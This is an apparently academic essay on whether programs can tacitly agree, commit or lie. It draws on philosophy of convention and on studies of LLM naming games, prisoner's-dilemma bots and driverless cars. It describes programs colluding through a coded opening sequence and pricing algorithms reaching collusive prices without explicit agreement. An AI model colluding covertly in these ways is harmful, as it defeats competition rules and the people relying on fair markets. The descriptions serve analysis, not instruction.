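# Can Artificial Agents Agree, Commit or Lie Without Saying So?

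## What it would mean for a program to agree without saying so

A tacit agreement is an agreement that people make or show by what they do, without stating its terms. If a customer leaves coins on a newsagent's counter and takes a paper, the customer and the newsagent would both call it a sale, even though neither has spoken. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that people may bind themselves by words alone, actions alone or, most often, both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) recounts. Computer programs now take part in similar dealings. They play games against one another, set prices in competition and share the road with pedestrians, and their conduct sometimes leads others to rely on what they will do next.

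Whether such conduct could be an agreement, a commitment or a lie depends on several questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the conduct works like an agreement, in that each side can rely on the other. Another is whether it binds anyone, so that a failure would wrong somebody. If it does, the party bound might be the program, the firm that runs it or the people who wrote it.

### Three cases

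In 2004 and 2005, researchers recreated the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had run about two decades earlier, in which programs meet in pairs and repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe their winning team of programs in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. The programs could not send each other messages, so each opened every match with the same pre-arranged series of moves and compared its opponent's opening with that series. If the two were the same, the program cooperated for the rest of the match, whatever happened; otherwise, it defected on every remaining move. One of the researchers, in the University of Southampton's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, spoke of a way for agents to "recognise and collude with one another". The researchers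 certainly had an agreement, since they chose the series beforehand. It is much less clear that the two programs in a match also agreed, since each ran a comparison and took the branch that the researchers had written for a positive result.

The next case involves no such prior agreement. Two sellers of the same product each use a program that adjusts prices by trial and error, based on its own past profits. The programs exchange no messages and nobody has told them to keep prices up, yet prices settle above the competitive level. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) calls this algorithmic collusion and dates the concept to around 2015. It also happens outside simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by language models, cites a finding that margins on German petrol rose where both firms in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not where only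 one had. If the two managers had fixed those prices over the telephone, they would have formed a cartel, but they may never have spoken. If anyone agreed to anything, it was either the programs or the firms acting through them.

Suppose a driverless car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. The car brakes early, and she takes this to mean that it is giving way and steps out. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) describes a planner designed to produce this effect. The planner models how a pedestrian gathers evidence that a vehicle is yielding. Comfortable braking may give her too little evidence, so the planner brakes more conspicuously when the situation is ambiguous. The absence of a driver matters less than one might expect. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) concludes that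 pedestrians generally cannot see the driver and decide mainly by the vehicle's motion, although most say they make eye contact before crossing. Harkin, in *Interaction at Intersections*, likewise reports that deceleration affects how pedestrians and cyclists behave towards both driven and automated vehicles, though she notes that the evidence comes largely from simple manoeuvres. If the car speeds up again when the pedestrian is halfway across, her prediction was plainly wrong, but it is harder to say whether anyone also broke a commitment to her, and whether that would be the car, its owner or its manufacturer.

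### Explicit and non-explicit behaviour

Behaviour is explicit if it states an undertaking in words or in an agreed code, and non-explicit if it is conduct, silence or a pattern of moves that states none in either form. This distinction differs from the one between deeds and words.

When the rules of an auction make a nod count as a bid, a bidder who nods has made an explicit offer in a code that everyone in the room shares. The same nod to an acquaintance across the street offers nothing. *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020) makes the general point that people read nods and handshakes differently depending on the situation. Similarly, the content of a sentence does not always settle what the speaker is doing with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a forecast, an order or a threat. Someone who answers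 a request for a lift with "I'll be outside the station at six" has not mentioned a promise, but most people would feel let down if the car never came. The same entry notes that a person who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has promised nothing, even though the words are explicit.

Traffic researchers Markkula and eight co-authors draw the line differently. They call communication implicit when the behaviour also changes the road user's own movement or perception, and explicit when it only signals. Braking to give way is therefore implicit, while a wave, a flash of the headlights, a light panel on the car and a spoken word are all explicit. Behaviour counts as a signal if an observer can interpret it as one, whether or not the road user meant to give one. They chose this approach because there is currently no objective way to establish what a road user intends.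 This makes the definition convenient for machines, whose intentions are disputed. But it only identifies signals, and a signal that someone can read as a commitment may not be one. In the studies that Markkula and the co-authors review, some drivers flash their headlights to let another go first and others to announce that they are going first themselves, so a flash communicates neither meaning without a shared code.

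The two definitions classify the Southampton programs' opening moves differently. The moves affect the score, so by analogy with braking they would count as implicit communication in the traffic researchers' sense. They also spell out a code that the designers had agreed on, which makes them an explicit sign of membership. But the code signals only that the player belongs to the team. The designers arranged the subsequent cooperation in advance, and no move in the match offers or accepts it.

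An agreement is an arrangement about what two or more parties will each do, which each accepts given that the others accept it too. A commitment lets others count on a party's future conduct or hold the party to it. The word covers binding oneself, keeping to a plan and owing something to someone, which can occur separately. A convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, where another regularity would have worked as well. To assert a claim is to put it forward as true in a way that makes one answerable for it. To lie, on the usual definition, is to assert what one believes false in order to deceive.

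According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a promise creates a duty that the promisor takes on voluntarily and owes only to the person who received the promise. A convention can exist without any such duty, so two pricing programs might follow one without having agreed to anything. A car that brakes and then accelerates may badly mislead a pedestrian without asserting anything, and "lie" would then be the wrong word, however the car works internally.

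### The prisoner's dilemma and common knowledge

The tournament game is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of situations in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The two players choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is the row player's score, and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
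| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. So each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Suppose the game is repeated and one player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. An opponent that always cooperates scores 3 a round. One that defects once and then returns to cooperation scores 5, then 0 when tit-for-tat retaliates, for a total of 5 over two rounds instead of 6. One that defects for good scores 5 and then 1 in every later round, so it is level with steady cooperation after two rounds and falls 2 points further behind in each round after that. Switching to defection against tit-for-tat therefore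 raises a player's total only on the final move, and the players in the tournaments did not know how many rounds there would be. Each player has a reason to keep cooperating as long as the other does, although neither has promised to.

Rival sellers are in a similar position. Keeping prices high together corresponds to mutual cooperation, undercutting to defection, and the price war that follows to retaliation. But *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, notes that while some pricing programs learn something like tit-for-tat, others reach high prices through statistical mistakes. Only the first kind behave as if they had an understanding with a rival. When high prices come from mistakes, there may be no threat of retaliation sustaining them, and it is doubtful that the programs have anything that works like an agreement.

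Rogers and colleagues designated a leader in the Southampton team to help one member win the whole tournament. When an ordinary member recognised the leader, it kept cooperating while the leader defected, so it scored 0 a round and the leader scored 5. No party looking after its own score would accept those terms. They make sense only as part of a plan by the people who entered the team, which is some reason to attribute the agreement to those people.

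Agreements and conventions usually depend not only on matching behaviour but also on each party being able to rely on what the other expects. Philosophers call the strongest form of this common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late. Each may still think that she alone knows, and so cannot predict what the others will do. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told him this. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and that they know she knows.

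Programs that coordinate through moves may lack these upper levels, or anything that serves the same purpose. In the noisy tournaments, about one move in ten went wrong at random. Each Southampton program checked only its opponent's opening, so a program that made an error in its own opening could recognise its partner while the partner failed to recognise it. It would then cooperate unconditionally for the rest of the match while its partner defected. The gap at the crossing is different. A pedestrian who sees a driver's head turn has some evidence that the driver has noticed her, but an automated vehicle's sensors, as Markkula et al. note, do not visibly point at anything. She can see that the car is slowing but may not be able to tell whether it is slowing for her.

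### The sceptical argument

The obvious objection to saying that programs agree is that they only do what their programming makes them do. That description covers both fixed programs and learned policies. The designers of a fixed program, such as tit-for-tat or any member of the Southampton team, set its response to every input in advance. A learned policy is a rule of behaviour that a system acquired through training and that nobody wrote out. For example, the designers of a pricing learner give it a goal, profit, and a procedure for adjusting prices based on results, but they may have to run it to find out what it does when a rival cuts its price. Once training stops, a learned policy may turn inputs into outputs just as rigidly as a fixed program does. The two still differ in where the rule came from, and therefore in whether anyone chose it.

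A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a learned policy for producing text. Its numerical settings start out random. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the settings to reduce the error. In use, the model extends a text one token at a time. The added text may well read "I promise to send it by Friday". The wording is then explicit, but everything else about the promise is in doubt. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, considers an ordinary email that makes the recipient a promise, and asks whether the recipient really has one now that a machine may have written the email.

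Set out in steps, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. A party to an agreement must understand what it is agreeing to, and that someone else is agreeing to it as well.
2. It must be free to do otherwise.
3. It must be answerable, so that the other party can call it to account if it fails to perform.
4. A system that only carries out its programming has no understanding, no freedom to do otherwise and no answerability.
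5. Therefore such a system cannot agree to anything, whether by conduct or in words.

The argument is valid, and it needs only one of its three requirements. If agreement requires understanding and programs lack it, the conclusion follows even if the claims about freedom and answerability are wrong. An opponent therefore has to answer all three, for each either denying that agreement requires it or showing that some program meets it. The same argument applies to commitments and lies, though a requirement that is plausible for agreement may be less plausible for, say, commitment in the sense of keeping to a plan.

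Philosophical analysis of convention and tacit agreement is relevant to whether the three requirements are correct. Experiments on how people judge machines are also relevant, but only in a limited way. They can show what ordinary speakers require before they call something a promise or a lie, but a program doesn't understand just because most survey respondents say it does.

The evidence on whether programs understand comes from experiments with systems that coordinate through moves or talk, and from arguments about what training can teach. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, starts from the claim that statistical patterns in text are never enough to determine what causes what. He holds that understanding other minds is a matter of understanding causes, such as how beliefs and desires lead to action, and concludes that language models have no concept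 of a belief or an intention. On his account, asserting and promising require a speaker who intends to affect a hearer's mind, so the models can do neither. He acknowledges that the claim about causes is contested and that the models do fairly well on standard tests of reasoning about other minds, but he attributes those results to a different mechanism from the human one. The same objection could be raised about the experiments, since programs might also coordinate successfully through a different mechanism.

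The requirement of freedom is oddly hard to apply to commitment. In the strategic sense, an agent commits itself by removing its own options so that others can count on what it will do. A fixed program has no options to remove, and it is disputed whether this makes it incapable of commitment or unusually good at it. Experiments on learned policies bear on the related question of whether a system that might have learned some other behaviour could, in any useful sense, have done otherwise.

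Philosophers disagree about answerability, and courts have more to say about it than about the other requirements. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that promises and assertions always generate commitments towards the person who hears them, and that treating a chatbot as someone's proxy still leaves no one who holds those commitments. He concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or the notion of responsibility has to be widened. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, holds that an AI system can be accountable if it is sufficiently committed to the relevant norms, and he proposes conditions for this that researchers could test. Contract law focuses on the person who uses the program, who may be bound whatever the program is. In competition law, liability can depend on whether there was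 an agreement at all. According to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), many jurisdictions prohibit only explicit agreements to coordinate prices, and pricing programs can reach the same prices without one.

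## Convention: coordination that nobody agreed on

### Hume's rowers

David Hume wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that two men pulling the oars of a boat do it "by an agreement or convention", although neither has promised the other anything. The boat moves only if they row in time, so each fits his stroke to the other's. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of Hume's account (*Convention*, 2007), each participant in a convention believes that the others are keeping to it, which gives him a reason to keep to it too, because everyone gains when they all do.

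One can take the word "agreement" in Hume's sentence literally. *How Conventional Is a Promise?* argues that Hume always uses "convention" to mean an act, or a series of acts, of entering into agreement, never a rule. In that case, the rowers do agree, but without promising anything. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* revived the subject, wanted a theory that needed no agreement, spoken or tacit.

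Hume did not start from promises because he thought promising itself depended on convention. Explaining conventions by promises would then be circular. Pomona College's *Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, separates the claim that a promise would have made no sense before there were human conventions from the claim that, even if it had made sense, it would not have bound anyone. Language raises a similar problem, which Bertrand Russell illustrated with a parliament of speechless elders who meet to agree on what to call a cow.

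So a program that cannot promise might still take part in a convention. The sceptic requires understanding, freedom and answerability of any party to an agreement, but coordination may be possible without some of them.

### Lewis's definition, clause by clause

Lewis based his account on coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in more than one way and gain by doing so. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together and do not care which of two restaurants they go to. Each scores 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. A convention, for Lewis, is a regularity that solves a recurring problem of this kind. His conditions come to this:

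1. Everyone in the population conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and prefers general conformity provided that at most one person deviates.
4. There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at most one person deviated from it.
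5. All of this is common knowledge in the population.

Fixed programs can be more regular than people. A car programmed to keep right will never drift left out of absent-mindedness. Language models are less regular, since they usually choose each token partly at random, but Lewis's final definition of convention allows occasional exceptions. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) also allows them, counting a population of model-driven agents as having reached consensus once more than 98% of recent attempts to coordinate succeed.

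The keep-right car has no expectations, because it would do the same on an empty road. Suppose the designers had programmed it to keep to whichever side most of the last ten oncoming cars had used. This program is just as fixed, but it stores an estimate of what the next car will do. Game theorists call this sort of rule fictitious play. A player works out how often the others have made each choice and picks the best reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as mechanical statistical inference, with no reasoning about how others reason. Whether a stored frequency is an expectation is partly a matter of definition. But Lewis requires only an expectation about conduct, so Tiehen's argument that language models have no concept of a belief would not be enough to disqualify them at this point.

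Preferences are harder to find in a program. The keep-right car contains no ranking of outcomes, though its designers prefer to avoid collisions. A program that learns from rewards comes closer, since it gets a higher reward when it matches its partner and would have learned to keep left if the other cars had. But the reward is part of the training procedure, and the finished policy can run without it. The policy behaves as if it preferred to match, which is enough to predict what it will do, but Lewis was describing rational agents who act on preferences they actually have.

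The same clause excludes some patterns that matter in markets. The economist Robert Sugden argues that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might follow a version of tit-for-tat as a convention. Lewis's definition rules this out, because a player always prefers the other to cooperate, even when tit-for-tat requires the other to retaliate. Sugden's account therefore drops the requirement that everyone prefer general conformity. Two pricing programs that had learned to punish each other's price cuts could share a convention in Sugden's sense but not in Lewis's.

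Lewis requires that a convention have an alternative that the parties would want to follow if the others did. The keep-right car doesn't meet this requirement, even though its designers could have written "left". If every other driver moved to the left, it would stay on the right and crash, whereas the car that counts oncoming traffic would switch. A learned policy could fail in the same way if training had ended before the others changed sides. To meet the requirement, a program's conduct must depend on what others do, and designers can write that dependence by hand or leave it to training.

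Common knowledge is the hardest condition. Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge. The counting car estimates what other cars will do but not what they estimate, so it does not reach even the second level. It is doubtful, though, that conventions need common knowledge. Sillari (2008), in *Common Knowledge and Convention*, notes that evolutionary models do without it in certain classes of games, though he allows that it may belong in an accurate description of human conventions. Simple programs thus fail Lewis's full definition, but some would pass a version that left out common knowledge and defined expectation and preference by behaviour.

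### How two devices can learn a code

Lewis also used his theory to explain how signals get their meaning. In one of his examples, a sexton hangs lanterns in a belfry to tell Paul Revere whether the British troops are coming by land or by sea. Suppose the two are equally likely. The sexton sees which it is and shows one lantern or two. Revere sees the lanterns but not the troops, and warns people of an attack by land or by sea. Both score 1 if the warning is correct and 0 otherwise.

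The sexton has four possible strategies, since he can assign either signal to each state, and Revere has four ways of assigning a warning to each signal. The table gives the average score for each of the 16 pairs.

| Sexton's strategy | Revere: one = land, two = sea | Revere: one = sea, two = land | Revere: always "land" | Revere: always "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Land: one; sea: two** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
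| **Land: two; sea: one** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always one** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always two** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Lewis called the two pairs that always score 1 signalling systems. One lantern means land in one system and sea in the other, and nothing about lanterns favours either. In the two pairs that always score 0, the sexton and Revere use opposite codes. In the other twelve, the sexton ignores the troops, Revere ignores the lanterns, or both, so Revere gives the same warning whichever way the troops come and is right half the time.

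The sexton and Revere could reason their way into a signalling system or agree on one, but a system can form without reasoning or agreement. Two devices that draw balls from boxes could replace them. The sending device has one box for land and one for sea, each containing a ball marked "one lantern" and a ball marked "two lanterns". The receiving device has a box for each signal, each containing a ball marked "land" and a ball marked "sea". On each round, both devices draw a ball at random from the relevant box, act on it and put it back. If the warning was correct, each device adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same box. If the warning was wrong, nothing changes.

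At the start, the warning is correct half the time. Suppose that on the first round the troops come by land, the sender shows one lantern and the receiver warns of land. The sender's land box now has two balls for one lantern and one for two lanterns, and the receiver's one-lantern box has two balls for land and one for sea. If the troops come by land again, the chance of a correct warning is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18. If they come by sea, it is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12. The average chance has risen from 1/2 to 37/72, about 51.4%.

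The sender's sea box has not changed, yet a correct warning of an attack by sea is now more likely to come through two lanterns (1/4) than through one (1/6). A lucky success with one state has made the devices more likely to use the other signal for the other state. Over many rounds these small advantages compound, and the devices end up with a code. Neither device ever has a belief about the other, or any record apart from the balls in its own boxes.

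The philosopher Brian Skyrms reached a similar conclusion using replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy spreads through a population in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In certain signalling games, almost every initial mix of strategies leads to a signalling system, and the mix determines which one. Other theorists have tried to derive replicator dynamics from individual learning, including learning by reinforcement.

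The economist H. Peyton Young and others doubt that replicator dynamics describes people. It suits animals with inherited behaviour, whereas people mostly act on beliefs and desires. This objection is weaker for programs. Sugden raises a more serious one. Any record of past play fits many predictions about future play, so learners will converge only if they generalise from the record in the same way. The two devices do this because their designer gave them matching boxes, with "one lantern" as a single category for both. The designer therefore decided what would count as a signal, though not what the signals would mean.

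### Conventions that the parties do not understand

Some philosophers would count the devices' code as a convention because they think Lewis credits the parties with too much understanding. In 1975, Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who have one language and believe, as a matter of religion, that no other is possible. They know of no alternative, so they fail Lewis's test, but their language still seems conventional. Burge holds that the language is arbitrary because of the speakers' situation, not because of anything in their minds. They have it through historical accident, not because of any biological, psychological or sociological law, and with similar effort they could have learned another that did the same job. The two devices have no idea of an alternative either, but a different first success could have led them to the opposite code.

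Ruth Millikan (2005) gives reason no essential role in convention. She defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent. People reproduce a pattern when their behavior would have been correspondingly different if the earlier instances had been different. Reproduction alone is not sufficient for a convention. Children learn from their parents to loosen a stuck lid in hot water, but this is not a convention because they keep doing it because it works. Shaking hands is a convention because they could have learned another greeting that would have served equally well.

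Language models fit Millikan's definition easily. A model that begins a letter with "Dear" does so because the letters in its training data began that way, and if those letters had begun with another word, the model's would too. A fixed program that prints "Dear" also reproduces the precedent, but only through the programmer who copied it. If people changed how they began letters, the program would keep printing "Dear" until somebody rewrote it.

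A critic may reply that these are not real conventions, because nobody is entitled to complain when they are broken. If the receiving device began to warn of the sea whenever it detected one lantern, the sender's score would fall, but the receiver would not have wronged it. By contrast, a host may reproach a guest who ignores a convention of etiquette. Andrei Marmor and Margaret Gilbert both argue that conventions concern what people should do as well as what they do. One of Gilbert's main criticisms of Lewis is that his definition leaves out obligation, and the same criticism applies to Burge and Millikan.

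The critics are drawing a real distinction, but they have had trouble explaining what kind of "should" is involved. Someone who breaks a convention of dress may be acting neither immorally nor against her own interests. A signal can also carry information even if nobody has a right to complain when it is false. Revere can act on the lanterns whether or not the sexton owes him an honest report. The objection matters much more to a pedestrian who wants to know whether anyone owes it to her to make sure that a braking car stops.

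### Language models that settle on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether populations of language models form conventions. They used the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to produce the same word. Each population normally had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The simulation repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included a record of its last five interactions and described a two-player game without mentioning a population. Agents received no reward for agreement across the whole group.

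Populations of each of the four models tested settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 15 rounds of play across the population, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also converged. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which individual agents preferred before they had any history of play. Lewis called such an option salient, following the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York without arranging it beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station.

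With the list of ten letters, which did not include A, the winner varied from run to run, but some letters won more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues tested a version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After a success they almost always repeated their letter (99.4%), and after a failure they almost always switched (97.3%). By the third interaction they were choosing M 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped. This bias appeared as the agents interacted, so a test of isolated agents with no history would have missed it.

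The team then took populations that had already settled on a letter and added fixed programs of the keep-right kind, which always used the other letter whatever the rest did. If there were enough of these programs, all the other agents switched. The share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. This is good evidence that the ordinary agents used their letter because others did, which distinguishes a convention from a shared habit.

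It is less clear that the agents had the preferences Lewis requires. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that the agents often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score, although their instructions were to maximise their own.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticised the study on two grounds. First, after a match, the simulation code limits an agent's options to the word that matched, which they argued makes later agreement trivial. Second, they suspected that the models had read about such games during training. When they described the game to 14 models, ten times each, most recognised it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice.

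In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the narrowing rule is standard in naming games and does not explain how pairs that first match on different words later share one word. If every agent stuck to its first successful word, as the models recommended, the population would remain divided. They also asked the models whether the game involved a single partner or a whole population, and the models chose a single partner every time. This makes it less likely that the models were recalling research on naming games, most of which concerns populations.

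The criticism weakens the claim that the conventions arose spontaneously more than the claim that they were conventions. People also learn from others to repeat what worked, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention a finding that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium in coordination games. The models could hardly have learned from their training data which of ten letters a particular group would adopt. But the reply creates a new problem for applying Lewis's definition. If the models assumed they were playing with one partner, they had no expectations about a population, so the population had no common knowledge of its convention.

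In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) removed the rewards and still found convergence among agents running on GPT-4o. In his mathematical model, each agent has a probability of using each word, and a listener shifts its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the word it hears. If α is 0.1, a listener split evenly between "dog" and "cat" moves to 55–45 after hearing "dog". It is then slightly more likely to use "dog" itself, which influences the next listener. If agents could pass on their exact probabilities instead of a single word, a group that began evenly split would stay that way.

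Chance matters less in larger groups. Tanaka measures polarisation on a scale that runs from 1/K, when a group of N agents is evenly split between K words, to 1 at full consensus. From an even split, a single exchange increases polarisation by (α²/N²)(1 − 1/K) on average, so the increase is ten thousand times smaller in a group a hundred times larger. This slower change gives slight biases time to determine the outcome. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, the winning word varied from run to run in groups of eight, whereas groups of 800 consistently chose "cat".

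Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across four models and eleven pairs of words in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. To simulate large groups, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, and drew the agents' choices from those records. Above a certain size, every population that reached consensus chose the same word. This threshold was two agents for one combination of model and word pair, and around 10,000 for another. The favoured word also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although individual agents started with nearly the same preferences.

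These results make it doubtful that large populations of identical models have conventions in Burge's sense. If every group above the threshold would choose the same word, the choice is not a historical accident but a result of how the model responds, much as a psychological law might fix what people do. Cailin O'Connor proposes treating arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely each outcome was to emerge. On that view, a group of eight GPT-4o agents has a more conventional word for a cat than a group of 800. Every population in these studies consisted of copies of one model, so its members had the common way of generalising that Sugden says learners need. The studies therefore do not show that different models would converge on a convention.

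Convergence also depends on who interacts with whom. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each could interact with only three neighbours. They ran 432 simulations on eight networks, with agents that remembered their last two, five or ten interactions. In the more centralised networks, several conventions tended to coexist. Longer memories made agents in these networks settle sooner, but without agreeing on a single convention.

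Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that fictitious play, the rule the counting car followed, predicted the agents' choices well. They conclude that the agents acted on beliefs about their partners and did not merely repeat what had worked. That would help show that the agents meet Lewis's expectation clause. But the prompt told each agent to decide which letter was most likely to succeed in the next round, which amounts to asking for a prediction about the partner, so the result may reflect the instructions more than what the agents would do without them.

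### Meaning without obligation

A convention can give meaning to a wordless act. Two lanterns mean "by sea" only because people use them that way, and once they do, someone can inform or deceive Revere with lanterns as well as with a sentence. Drivers have no such convention for flashing their headlights, so a flash has no settled meaning. If cars and pedestrians relied on early braking as a sign that a car will stop, braking could come to mean that without anyone agreeing to it.

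This would not by itself oblige anyone to stop. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, but his argument uses premises that are not part of the definition. When a convention is in force, each participant can see that the others expect and want her to conform, and conforming also serves her own preferences. Lewis adds that, other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both their own preferences and those of others. So she ought to conform, and others will tend to reproach or distrust her if she does not.

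A pedestrian facing a driverless car clearly has expectations and preferences. It is doubtful that the car's program has preferences in the sense Lewis's argument needs, and just as doubtful that it can have obligations. The firm that operates the car does have preferences and can find out what pedestrians expect, so the argument might establish an obligation for the firm. If two programs have settled on a name and no people rely on it, the argument applies only if the programs' own preferences count.

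Even an obligation on the firm would not be a promise to the pedestrian. On Lewis's argument, the firm ought to conform, but the pedestrian gains no special power to demand this or waive it. Hume explained the binding force of promises by a further convention, under which anyone who says "I promise" expresses a resolution and accepts a penalty for failing to carry it out. A wordless act can have the same effect where people by convention treat it as an undertaking, as they do a bidder's nod. A convention that early braking means "this car will stop" would not be enough, because those words could be a forecast as easily as a promise.

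## Tacit agreement: what it requires of the parties

Two strangers who happen to be walking side by side may match each other's pace without thinking about it. If one turns down a side street, the other has no cause for complaint. Two friends out for a walk together may move in the same way, but if one turns off without a word, the other can fairly ask where he is going. The friends seem to have an agreement and the strangers are only coordinating, although neither pair has said anything about walking together.

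Philosophers disagree about what entitles the friend to ask. Some think the two have made a joint commitment, while others think each has led the other to rely on him. The difference matters for programs because making a joint commitment seems to require a certain understanding, whereas people can rely on almost anything, including a clock.

### Joint commitment

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, starts from the decisions that people make alone. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way and then scolds herself. Her decision gave her a reason to go there, even if she made it on a whim, and she could have got rid of that reason by changing her mind. A joint commitment does for two or more people what a decision does for one. It works like this:

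1. Each party openly expresses that it is ready to commit itself, together with the other, to some plan.
2. It is common knowledge between them that both have done so.
3. Both are then committed, at the same moment and by the same commitment.
4. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, unless they have some special understanding that allows it.
5. Each has the standing to demand that the other conform, and to rebuke the other for failing to.

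If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily answers "Yes! Let's", they have done all that is necessary to agree. They could also have agreed without words, since Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, counts an emphatic nod as an act of agreement. She compares a decision to a lock that one key will open, and a joint commitment to a lock that needs at least two keys, of which each party holds only one.

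Having the standing to demand something is different from being right to demand it. A robber with a gun has no standing to demand anyone's money. A man whose friend has agreed to meet him for lunch does have standing to insist that she come, but he would be wrong to insist if her child had just fallen ill.

Gilbert finds this notion of standing missing from Lewis's account of convention. Lewis expected people to reproach anyone who breaks a convention, but someone can have reason to disapprove without being in a position to rebuke. A passenger on a bus may think a passing motorist foolish for ruining his gearbox, but the motorist does not owe it to her to change gear properly. Rational agents could also, in theory, keep to a convention for ever without treating it as a norm. Gilbert thinks that Lewis's account and hers may describe different phenomena, both important. If so, the language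 models that settled on a letter could have a convention in Lewis's sense without any of them having standing to complain about the others.

### Why an agreement is more than two promises

Gilbert gives the example of a couple, Mike and Jane. Mike suggests that he walk their dog, Fido, at three and that Jane give Fido his dinner at five, and Jane accepts. They seem to become bound at the same time, when she accepts. This counts against the usual view that an agreement is an exchange of promises. On that view, Mike would be bound as soon as he had made his promise, while Jane was still free.

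The usual view faces a more serious difficulty if Mike never takes Fido out. He has broken his promise, but Jane has not broken hers, so on this view she must still feed the dog at five. Gilbert thinks this is wrong, because an agreement no longer binds one party once the other has broken it. Jane should presumably still feed Fido because he is hungry, but not because she agreed to.

Making the promises conditional does not help. Suppose Mike promises to walk the dog if Jane feeds it, and Jane promises to feed it if Mike walks it. These promises do not yet give either of them a reason to act, because each first needs grounds for thinking that the other will. Similarly, two programs that each cooperated only after the other had done so would never cooperate. Tit-for-tat avoids this by cooperating on the first move, but it does so before the other player has committed to anything.

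Gilbert concludes that an agreement is a joint decision, which creates both parties' obligations at once and ends them together. Defenders of the usual view reply that her examples are exchanges of promises only in a thin sense, and that a fuller exchange could produce an agreement. Even if they are right, her argument provides a useful test for whether two programs have agreed. Each program must have something like an undertaking, and something must tie the two undertakings together.

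### Plans that fit together

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, explains joint action without introducing a new kind of commitment. On his account, when two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, and that they do so because of both their intentions. Their plans also mesh, which means that the pair could carry out both, and all of this is common knowledge between them. The painters may have different reasons for doing the work, but their plans do not mesh if one means to paint the whole house red and the other means to paint it blue.

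Bratman's conditions for shared intention do not mention obligation. He accepts that people who share an intention usually owe each other something, but he attributes this to promises they have made or reliance they have encouraged. On his view, two people can share an intention to sing a duet even if each has warned the other that he accepts no obligation to finish it. Gilbert could reply that the singers have arranged beforehand that either may cancel, which her account permits.

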